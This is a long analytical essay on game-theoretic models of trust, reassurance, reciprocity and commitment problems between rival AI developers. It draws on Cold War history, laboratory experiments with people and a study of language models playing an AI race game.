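Two developers play a game with two rounds. They start with the same trust in each other, *t*, and in each round they simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises its trust. The second round uses the payoffs given at the start for benign and hostile developers, and the first round uses those payoffs multiplied by α. If α is 0.5, two benign developers that cooperate in the first round get 1 each instead of 2, and a developer that cooperates with a defector loses 0.5 instead of 1.

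Suppose *t* is below 1/2, the trust threshold for a one-round game. Benign developers might still cooperate in the first round while hostile ones defect. The first round would then reveal each developer's type, and two benign developers could safely cooperate in the second.

Benign and hostile players gain equally from looking benign. With probability *t*, the rival is benign and will cooperate in the second round with a player it trusts. A benign player then gets 2 by cooperating too, and a hostile player gets 2 by exploiting the rival. Either would get 0 if the rival distrusted it. Cooperating in the first round therefore adds an average of 2*t* to either type's second-round payoff.

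The cost differs between the types. A hostile player always gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its rival does, so cooperating in the first round costs it α. A benign player gets 1 less if its rival defects but 1 more if its rival cooperates, so its average cost is α(1 − *t*) − α*t*, or α(1 − 2*t*). Hostile players defect if their cost is at least 2*t*, and benign players cooperate if theirs is at most 2*t*. Both conditions hold when

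2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If α is below this range, hostile players imitate benign ones. If it is above the range, benign players don't dare to cooperate.

At a trust of 0.2, the reward is 0.4, and only a benign player cooperates first if α is between 0.40 and 0.67. At an α of 0.5, for example, a hostile player would lose 0.5 by cooperating first, which is more than the reward, while a benign player would lose only 0.3. At an α of 0.3 the hostile player would cooperate first too, and at 0.8 neither would, because even the benign player would lose 0.48. The table gives the range of α at other levels of trust. These limits are illustrative, and payoffs other than those used here would give different ones.

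| Trust | Smallest α that deters hostile players | Largest α that benign players accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

The range never disappears, because the largest acceptable step, 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), is always bigger than the smallest useful one, 2*t*. But the range's width is 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), so halving trust shrinks it to less than a quarter of what it was. At a trust of 0.01, the largest acceptable step is only 2% bigger than the smallest useful one.

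Suppose two AI developers are considering a six-month joint pause, and the stakes of a pause are proportional to its length. If their trust is 0.2, they should begin with a pause of about ten weeks to four months. If it is 0.1, the first pause should last about 5 to 6.5 weeks. Real developers don't know each other's trust that precisely, and they may disagree about what a week's delay is worth. At a trust of 0.1, either problem could easily put the first pause outside the narrow range.

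A first step that looks large may also be small compared with what comes later. At a trust of 0.2, a hostile developer will imitate a benign one whenever the first round is worth less than 40% of the second. If the second round could bring a decisive strategic advantage, almost no ordinary pause would reach that threshold, so a developer could keep several pauses and still intend to break the one that mattered.

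### When the first step is the wrong size

Yoder and Haynes describe three further equilibria. If trust is low and the first round matters too much, both types defect in both rounds. If trust and α are both low, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players sometimes do too. Cooperation then raises trust only partly, so benign players cooperate only some of the time in the second round. If trust is high and the first round matters little, both types cooperate in that round, and hostile players defect in the second.

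In another equilibrium, all players defect in both rounds, however much they trust each other and whatever the stakes, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. Kydd sets it aside because players who trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle for defection when both would do better by cooperating. That seems reasonable for two governments with a long history of negotiation, but less so for two companies whose lawyers discourage them from talking.

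### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in an economics laboratory at Purdue University. In each of 18 sessions, participants played the two-round game between 24 and 43 times. A computer paired them at random for each game and showed them their own type, the stakes and the chance that their partner was benign. That chance was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and α took six values from 0.2 to 2. The second-round payoffs were the ones used above, rescaled to range from $0 to $1, so the limits on α are the same. Between rounds, players could earn another 50 cents by guessing their partner's type correctly, and they also reported how sure they were of the guess.

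There were thus 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In 14 of them, the model predicts that every pair of benign players will cooperate in the second round. The players did much worse:

| Starting trust | Result for pairs of benign players |
|---|---|
| All levels together | Just over 40% cooperated in the second round at the best stakes (α = 0.6) |
| 2/3 | 54% cooperated at the best stakes (α = 1) |
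| 1/3 | Between 20% and 40% cooperated when α was between 0.4 and 1 |

The stakes still mattered roughly as Kydd expected. When α was 0.2, benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round, but when it was 2 they made up almost 85%. Players' trust also rose more after a riskier act of cooperation. Since few people were willing to take the biggest risks, benign pairs did best at intermediate stakes.

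Low initial trust hindered reassurance more than the theory suggests. Kydd argued that benign states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start. When initial trust is 1/3 and α is 0.8 or 1, his model predicts that all benign pairs will succeed, yet most of those in the experiment failed. Yoder and Haynes point out that the range in which reassurance works in the model narrows as trust falls, so some extra difficulty is unsurprising. But the experiment casts doubt on the hope that people will find that range and use it.

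Many players were too cautious. 43% of benign players defected in situations where, given how other participants actually behaved, they should have cooperated first. With trust at 2/3 and α at 0.6, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91, while defecting earned $0.65. The cautious players also learned less from a partner's cooperation. When their partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time instead of 79%.

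Caution of this kind makes the right step smaller for everyone. Suppose only 60% of benign players are willing to cooperate first. A player with a trust of 1/3 then has only a 20% chance of meeting a cooperator, so the useful range for α falls from between 0.67 and 2 to between 0.40 and 0.67, the range for a trust of 0.2. This would help explain why, in Yoder and Haynes's trial sessions at a trust of 1/3, reassurance worked best at lower stakes than the model predicts.

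Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from company or government leaders. Yoder and Haynes suspect that experienced officials might come closer to the theory, but they see no proof of it. In other ways, the laboratory made trust easy to build, because players knew the exact odds that their partner was benign, saw every move clearly, and lost less than a dollar if they made a mistake.

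### Osgood's earlier proposal

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed building trust through limited steps nearly forty years before Kydd's model, in a method he called *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, or GRIT. One side makes a conciliatory move without waiting for an agreement, invites the other to respond, and makes a bigger move if the other does. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reported on a talk where he described possible moves, including giving up some foreign bases and making America's early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

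According to Matthew Bunn in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but large and unmistakable enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. These requirements are in effect Kydd's upper and lower limits, stated without the formula. The formula makes clear that reversibility has a drawback. A developer risks little by pausing if it can resume tomorrow, but a hostile developer would also give up little by doing the same.

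President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to Bunn, and in June 1963 he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union responded in kind, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty soon followed. Both sides also cut their military budgets, their production of nuclear material for weapons and their troops in Central Europe. Bunn counts this as a success for the method. But it came only months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments had unusually strong reasons to want calmer relations, so the method may deserve only part of the credit.

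GRIT cannot help if one side would rather keep racing than have both sides stop, a situation game theorists call *deadlock*. The reassurance game doesn't cover deadlock, because even its hostile players prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* examines talks in which the Soviet Union and the United States were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty by May 1955. The talks failed, and declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not want an agreement at the time.

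### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. Washington was then so suspicious that it gave the Soviet Union little credit for good behaviour. According to *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016), officials in Ronald Reagan's first administration assumed that when the Soviet Union seemed to comply with an arms treaty, it was hiding its violations.

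Kydd regards the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which abolished an entire class of nuclear missiles, as the first important costly signal. The next year the Soviet Union began to withdraw its army from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and remove tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who hoped to expand Soviet power would have needed those forces. In Kydd's view, Gorbachev kept taking steps that such a leader would have refused, until even very suspicious Americans changed their minds about him.

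The sequence fits the theory well, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because the game has so many equilibria that some version of it would fit almost any history. A hostile government that had run out of money might also have left Afghanistan and cut its army. The chapter *The End of the Cold War* describes both moves as retrenchment, which overstretched powers do whether or not they are benign. Rosato thinks the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other throughout.

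Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness made the concessions easier to sell in Moscow, but deny that it made them inevitable. They argue that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, Gorbachev's closest competitors for the leadership, would have inherited the same economy and most likely continued the confrontation. If this is right, the concessions were still informative, since a hostile leader in the same position would probably not have made them. This is the right comparison to make, although it rests on a guess about two men who never held the office.

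Another difficulty for the model is that Gorbachev kept cooperating although the United States gave him little in return. In the separating equilibrium, a benign player stops cooperating if its rival defects, because it concludes that the rival is hostile. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on INF missiles must also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. He complained to his colleagues that George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, had brought nothing new to their meeting in April. Yet in June Gorbachev accepted inspections at the sites where the missiles were made and stored, and in July he offered to give up shorter-range missiles as well, in both Asia and Europe.

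The Reagan administration neither matched Gorbachev's concessions nor exploited them. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later recalled that it had decided not to undermine the Soviet system, let other disputes hold up arms talks or gloat in public. Wheeler and colleagues think this restraint was enough for Gorbachev to continue making concessions. A model that gives players only two moves cannot represent this response. An AI developer that could not join a rival's pause might likewise reassure the rival by not poaching its customers or staff during it.

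### Whether the INF Treaty rested on trust or verification

When Reagan signed the INF Treaty, he quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The treaty allowed each side to station inspectors in the other's territory. A sceptic might say that it therefore relied on inspection rather than trust, because people who trust each other don't need inspectors.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that trust had to come first. Letting foreign inspectors into military sites made the Soviet Union more vulnerable, and concessions that might fail left Gorbachev vulnerable to his own hardliners. They believe he accepted both risks because he had come to trust Reagan at their meetings in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. When Gorbachev accepted on-site inspections of military activity in Europe in 1986, he overruled the General Staff, the Ministry of Defence and the KGB. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of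 the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason.

Part of this argument is nearly circular. Wheeler and colleagues treat a willingness to become vulnerable as the main sign of trust, so they cannot use Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections as independent evidence that trust led him to accept them. Better evidence comes from people around him, such as his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, who recalled that after Reykjavik, Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before. But people can remember events more favorably than they saw them at the time. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called the April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone, but his report to the Politburo that month was full of disappointment.

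The two explanations can be reconciled. Gorbachev may have needed some trust before he would let inspectors in, and both governments certainly needed inspectors to satisfy people who had no trust at all. Wheeler and colleagues concede the second point. This suggests that limited early steps between rival developers can make a later inspection agreement possible, even if they never create enough trust to make inspections unnecessary.

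Gorbachev also doubted whether Reagan could keep his word. Reagan had less than two years left in office, his party had lost control of the Senate and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened him. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish such doubts about *capacity* from doubts about intentions, which they call doubts about *authenticity*. A company's rivals have the same doubt about capacity when its owners can overrule its chief executive.

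### Steps a rival cannot exploit

Kydd advises a mistrustful state to start small. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, argues that this is not always necessary. The reason, as summarised in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, is that domestic policies can reveal a state's intentions without giving an untrustworthy rival anything to exploit. Most of the benefits and drawbacks of freeing political prisoners, for example, don't depend on what a rival does, but a government that scraps its missiles is in danger if its rival keeps them.

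The reassurance game shows how much this matters. Suppose a share β of the first-round payoff does not depend on the rival. For that share, a benign player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and a hostile player gets 1 and 2. Cooperating first still costs a hostile player α, so the lower limit stays at 2*t*. The cost to a benign player falls from α(1 − 2*t*) to

α[(1 − β)(1 − 2*t*) − β].

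At a trust of 0.1, the range was only 0.20 to 0.25. If a quarter of the payoff is independent of the rival, the upper limit rises to 0.57. If half of it is, the benign player's cost drops below zero, which means that it would rather cooperate in the first round even if doing so earned it no trust. The upper limit then disappears, and a mistrustful state can begin with something big. (These numbers apply McManus and her coauthors' idea to the payoffs used here.)

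They use the same Soviet case as Kydd but start it earlier. In 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Between 1986 and 1988 exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000, and the state relaxed its control over the press and the economy. These were enormous changes by Soviet standards, and several Western officials said the reforms had changed their view of the country. Margaret Thatcher, the British Prime Minister, took them as a sign that arms negotiations could succeed.

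We can't tell from the dates whether military or political steps mattered more. Gorbachev accepted military inspections in Europe the same year he released Sakharov, and some of the boldest political reforms came after the INF Treaty. But the reforms show that Kydd's first costly signal was probably not the first thing to change Western views, and that trust between bitter rivals doesn't have to begin with a small step.

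A domestic policy can reassure a rival only if it appeals less to hostile governments than to benign ones. The link between the policy and the government's intentions may be loose, and it has little to do with whether the policy is admirable. After Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a military coup in 1961, American officials feared he might be a communist. His harsh campaign against communists at home reassured them. They held back recognition and support at first, while Park pursued policies he wanted for his own reasons, and then invited him to the White House.

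AI companies can take comparable steps inside their own organisations. A company might protect employees who report dangers, or give independent directors the power to stop a release. Neither measure gives a competitor much to exploit, so even a very mistrustful developer could adopt either. But a company that protects its employees may still be eager to exploit a rival's pause. Giving directors the power to stop a release is better evidence of a company's intentions if they could also stop it from breaking a joint pause, because a company that planned to break one would not want them to have that power.

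## Reciprocity and punishment when trust is low

A developer that cannot convince its rival of its good intentions may still be able to maintain a joint pause, since even hostile players can cooperate if they expect to keep interacting. Whether they do depends on how much each values the future.

### How patient hostile developers must be

Take the two hostile developers from the start and let them play many rounds. In each round, both get 1 if both hold back and 0 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 2. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and from then on always races. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*. The *discount factor*, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to a developer now. Holding back for ever is worth

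1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ).

Racing is worth 2, because every later round brings nothing. Neither developer gains by breaking the pause if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which means that δ must be at least 1/2. More generally, if exploiting a rival pays *T*, mutual restraint pays *R* and mutual racing pays *P*, the condition is

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The discount factor δ combines impatience with the chance of a next round. If a developer values next round's payoff at 95% of this round's, and there is a 90% chance that the race continues, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Holding back is then worth 6.9, compared with 2 for racing. A chief executive who expects to lose the job within a year may have a much lower δ than the company's long-term shareholders.

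The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Patience makes cooperation possible, but if each developer expects the other to race in every round, both will race however patient they are.

A grim trigger is also dangerous when developers can misread each other. If monitoring wrongly reports a breach in 5% of rounds, the pause has only a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter a breach. With δ at 0.855, a hostile developer gains 1 immediately by breaching, then loses 0.855 + 0.731 = 1.59 over two rounds of mutual racing before the pause resumes. One round would reduce its payoff by only 0.855, which is too little to deter it.

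### When punishment loses its force

If the chance of another round drops from 90% to 50%, δ falls to 0.475 and the pause fails. A known final round is worse still. Both hostile developers will race in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, so they race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If a breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheater collects 2 in each of them, and the condition for holding back becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1/2. At a δ of 0.855, a hostile developer will keep the pause only if its rival would notice a breach within four rounds.

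Patience cannot solve the problem if a breach might put the cheat beyond punishment. Suppose racing during a rival's pause brings a probability *q* of an unassailable lead that pays *v* in every later round. Holding back is then best only if

2(1 − δ) + δ*qv* ≤ 1.

With *q* at 10% and *v* at 5, δ has to be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5. If *v* is above 10, no discount factor is high enough, because patience raises the value of a permanent lead as well as the value of permanent cooperation. A decisive strategic advantage could easily be worth more than ten times as much as an ordinary round of restraint.

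### Near and distant supremacy

*Evolutionary game theory* studies populations whose members follow rules of thumb and imitate whoever is doing well, as real developers may. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, use it to model a race of *W* rounds with a large prize at the end and a smaller market to share in each round. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. The risk is *p* for a developer unsafe in every round, and proportionately less for one unsafe only some of the time. Developers are always safe, always unsafe, or *conditionally safe*, which means they start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

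When the end is near, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two unsafe developers share it just as two safe ones do, but reach it *s* times as fast, so mutual safety is better for both only if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety needs a much higher risk than this to spread by imitation. Against an equal mix of rivals, a safe developer gets half the prize from safe rivals and nothing from unsafe ones. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from safe rivals and half from unsafe ones, which is three times as much, and gets it faster. Safe developers therefore do better only if 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or

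*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but imitation makes most of them unsafe. In simulations of a 100-round race, unsafe developers made up 81% of the population in the long run when the risk was 75%, and almost disappeared when it was 90%. Conditionally safe developers did no better than those that were always safe, because one safe round against an unsafe rival puts them behind, and copying the rival's speed afterwards never closes the gap. The upper threshold rises with more than two competitors, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

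When the race is very long, the prize hardly matters and developers' payoffs come mainly from what they earn in each round. In the main example, two safe developers get 1 each per round and two unsafe ones get 2 each before any setback. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one gets 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. Without monitoring, mutual safety is better for both once the risk of a setback exceeds 50%. Developers that are always safe spread only when the risk exceeds about 64%, because unsafe rivals keep exploiting them. Conditionally safe developers lose out only in the first round, which matters little in a long race, so they spread as soon as the risk passes 50%. With reciprocity, safe behaviour therefore spreads whenever mutual safety is better for both developers, even if nobody else catches those that cut corners.

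Below 50% in this example, developers do better when they are all unsafe. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a later version of the paper, Han, Pereira and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They checked that their results hold when a setback also hurts the other competitors, but they left out customers and bystanders. The level of risk worth accepting would be lower for a technology that could harm millions of people outside the industry.

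Talk of imminent breakthroughs could therefore also do damage. If it convinces developers that supremacy is near, they may stop reciprocating and start racing even when supremacy is far off.

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers in networks instead. A grid in which each developer competed with four neighbours changed almost nothing. Networks in which a few developers had very many connections produced much less unsafe development in both short and long races, especially when a developer's competitors also competed with one another. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms. Reciprocity plays no part in this result, because developers in the model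 are either always safe or always unsafe. The simulated populations also had at least 100 members, so the result may describe the many businesses that build on AI better than the few companies at the frontier, which don't have many similar firms to imitate.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticise Han and colleagues for assuming that something like natural selection can weed out unsafe developers, even though each failure may harm everyone. Stafford and Trager's preliminary model has two states that plan ahead. In every round, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", and the state that makes it gains in every later round while the other loses.

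The proposed deal is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. The lagging state stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets a stream of tested technology without doing the research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and accidents are rarer because only one state is experimenting.

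Whether both sides accept a deal depends on the gap between them. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or give up. If the benefits are moderate, it will keep racing however far behind it is, and a leader that is well ahead has little reason to offer it a deal. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is two discoveries, both accept, and when it is three or more, the leader refuses. If the loser of the race instead loses 1 in each later round rather than 4, no deal is possible at any distance. The laggard would accept one however close behind it was, but the leader has less to lose from a race and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, contrary to what one-shot race models suggest.

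The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop, but such a deal can unravel. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing earlier, and a leader that foresees that may never start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to punish a breach. Stafford and Trager also find cases where only payments work, notably when discoveries are so rare that the payments would last a long time. Rival states have no court to enforce a contract for a single large payment. Companies do, but competition law may well forbid them to pay a rival to stop competing.

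The deal can survive poor monitoring. A laggard that researches in secret keeps receiving the leader's knowledge, but an accident would expose the cheating. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is probably many rounds away, or if accidents are likely or severe. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. However, a run of failed research may leave the leader with nothing to share and end the deal by mistake.

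The main historical case of trading technology for restraint is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, so the superpowers added promises of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Alliances also explain some of this restraint, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help became more likely to seek a bomb. One historian, whom Stafford and Trager cite and dispute, denies that the treaty was such a bargain, because the United States also helped countries that stayed outside it. The negotiations are reasonably good evidence that states can agree to this kind of exchange,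 but the small number of nuclear powers is much weaker evidence that the exchange held the others back.

Trust matters again at the end of the race, when the leader keeps its last discovery to itself and the laggard can no longer punish it. In the model, the laggard knows exactly how much it will lose by coming second. A real laggard would have to judge how the winner would treat it, and would be much less willing to concede if it expected domination.

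### People in a repeated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5, and the payoffs were the same as in the earlier model (1, 2, 2.4 and 0.6). From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared them. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%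 depending on the group.

Two players who are always safe earn 9 points each from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59. Two who are always unsafe earn 18 and 50, or 68, if they avoid a setback. Mutual safety therefore pays better when

59 > 68(1 − *p*),

which is true once the maximum risk *p* is above about 13%.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both are always safe | Each earns on average if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
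|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

People thus chose the unsafe option more than half the time even when it was ruinous for both. They had some reason to, because a player who is unsafe once and then copies a safe rival can win by half a step at very little risk. Being safe unconditionally is therefore never an equilibrium among the simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han consider. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and copy each other.

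The experiment supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and people's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The group with a 10% maximum risk took more risks, but the researchers added it later. In that group, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. The difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

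The main findings come from unplanned analyses. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. That is consistent with reciprocity, but the effect shrank by more than half and fell just short of statistical significance in a further analysis that allowed some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

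Evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead when both had just chosen the safe one, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After an unsafe choice of their own, players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were behind. The experiment also had no group that worked without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

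### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the same two-player game and compared 420 of their game records with those of 340 people. The models' average behaviour varied widely.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
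| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A program that grouped similar games found eleven patterns of play. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, and in both of those the two players began by choosing safety. Opus also responded far more strongly than people to the stated danger. It made the unsafe choice in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns.

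Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that took safety advice from a language model could thus get almost any policy it wanted by changing the description.

These choices may not reflect strategic reasoning. When Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Giving such a model the arithmetic for the current round changed how it played. They did not report this test for the seven models they compared, so a low rate of unsafe choices could come from good planning or from a bias toward the word "safe".

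### From the game to real laboratories

A game like this can test whether a proposed mechanism works on people at all. If participants had become careful as soon as safety left both of them better off, it would have been harder to believe that rivalry alone could keep developers reckless. The percentages don't apply to companies, because they depend on the size of the prize, the speed gained by cutting corners and the wording of the instructions.

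The game also differs from an AI race in some ways that make cooperation easier and others that make it harder. Players saw their rival's last choice, so they could respond to a breach at once. A real laboratory may not learn for months that a competitor has skipped its tests, which makes punishment weaker. But laboratories can talk, sign agreements and answer to regulators, which the players could not do. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on other people.

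## Promises made before one side gains overwhelming power

A threat to resume racing restrains a developer only while its rivals could still catch up. Suppose A expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage next year and promises B today never to use it to dominate B. By the time the promise matters, B will be unable to punish A for breaking it. If A would gain by breaking the promise then, B has little reason to believe it now, even if A is sincere. Game theorists call this a *commitment problem*.

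### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained how a commitment problem can lead to war between states that understand each other perfectly. War destroys wealth and lives, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, but nobody can make them keep to it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

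The problem also arises when one side is about to become stronger. In a model from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states A and B divide a yearly income of 1. War destroys a share *d* of the income for good, and the winner takes the rest. A's chance of winning is *p* this year, but will rise by Δ next year and stay there. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year. If it waits, A will be able to get (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) by fighting and won't accept less, so B can keep at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*). If the states are patient enough to ignore the first year's income, B does better by fighting now when

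Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose A's chance of winning will jump from 30% to 70%, and war would destroy a fifth of the income. B gets 0.56 a year by fighting now and 0.44 by waiting, so it attacks, leaving A with only 0.24. Both would be better off with a permanent agreement that gave B 0.65 and A 0.35. But B knows that A would no longer accept 0.35 once it was strong enough to get 0.56 by fighting. When war destroys a fifth of the income, B attacks if A's chance of winning will jump by more than 25 percentage points. Slower changes are less dangerous, because A has time to compensate B out of current income as the balance shifts.

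B attacks here even though it is certain what A wants. As Fearon points out, B fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. Before 1914, Austrian and German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid an attack, but Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to its promise. This worry probably made Germany more willing to risk a world war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

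Learning more about a rival does not always prevent conflict. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions. Powell argues that Britain went to war after becoming more confident that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy him.

Fearon suggests that the rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory often let its rivals gain some too. Similarly, an AI developer could avoid gaining a decisive lead by sharing technology with its rivals. Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the leader shares older discoveries in return for restraint, keeps the laggard strong enough to respond to a breach, so the laggard doesn't have to rely on the leader's future goodwill.

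The size of each transfer matters, however. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that he might use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war. Fearon later found, as Powell reports, that states can avoid war through a series of concessions if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell shows that they may fight if a single concession changes it abruptly. Selling a rival a few more chips each year would thus be safer than a single sale that lets it build a system it could not have built before.

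### What a good record is worth near the end

A might point out that it has kept its promises for ten years. How much this should reassure B depends on why A kept them. If all players know each other's preferences and which round is the last, cooperation unravels from the end, so there is no point in building a reputation. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little doubt about a player's payoffs can make a reputation worth building. In the paper's example, a chain store that faces a series of new competitors may fight the early ones at a loss so that later ones are less sure it would give way.

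*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines the same incentive when one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are unclear. Reliable behaviour is the only way to become credible, so even someone with bad motives may be reliable for a long time. The paper also describes when it is advantageous to exploit that reputation.

Suppose a hostile A gains 1 a year from being trusted, and values each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's. Its reputation is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A will keep a promise if breaking it would gain only 2 or 3, but will break it to gain a decisive advantage worth 100. The advantage also reduces the value of the reputation, because A then needs partners less. If it needs none at all, it will break the promise for even a small gain.

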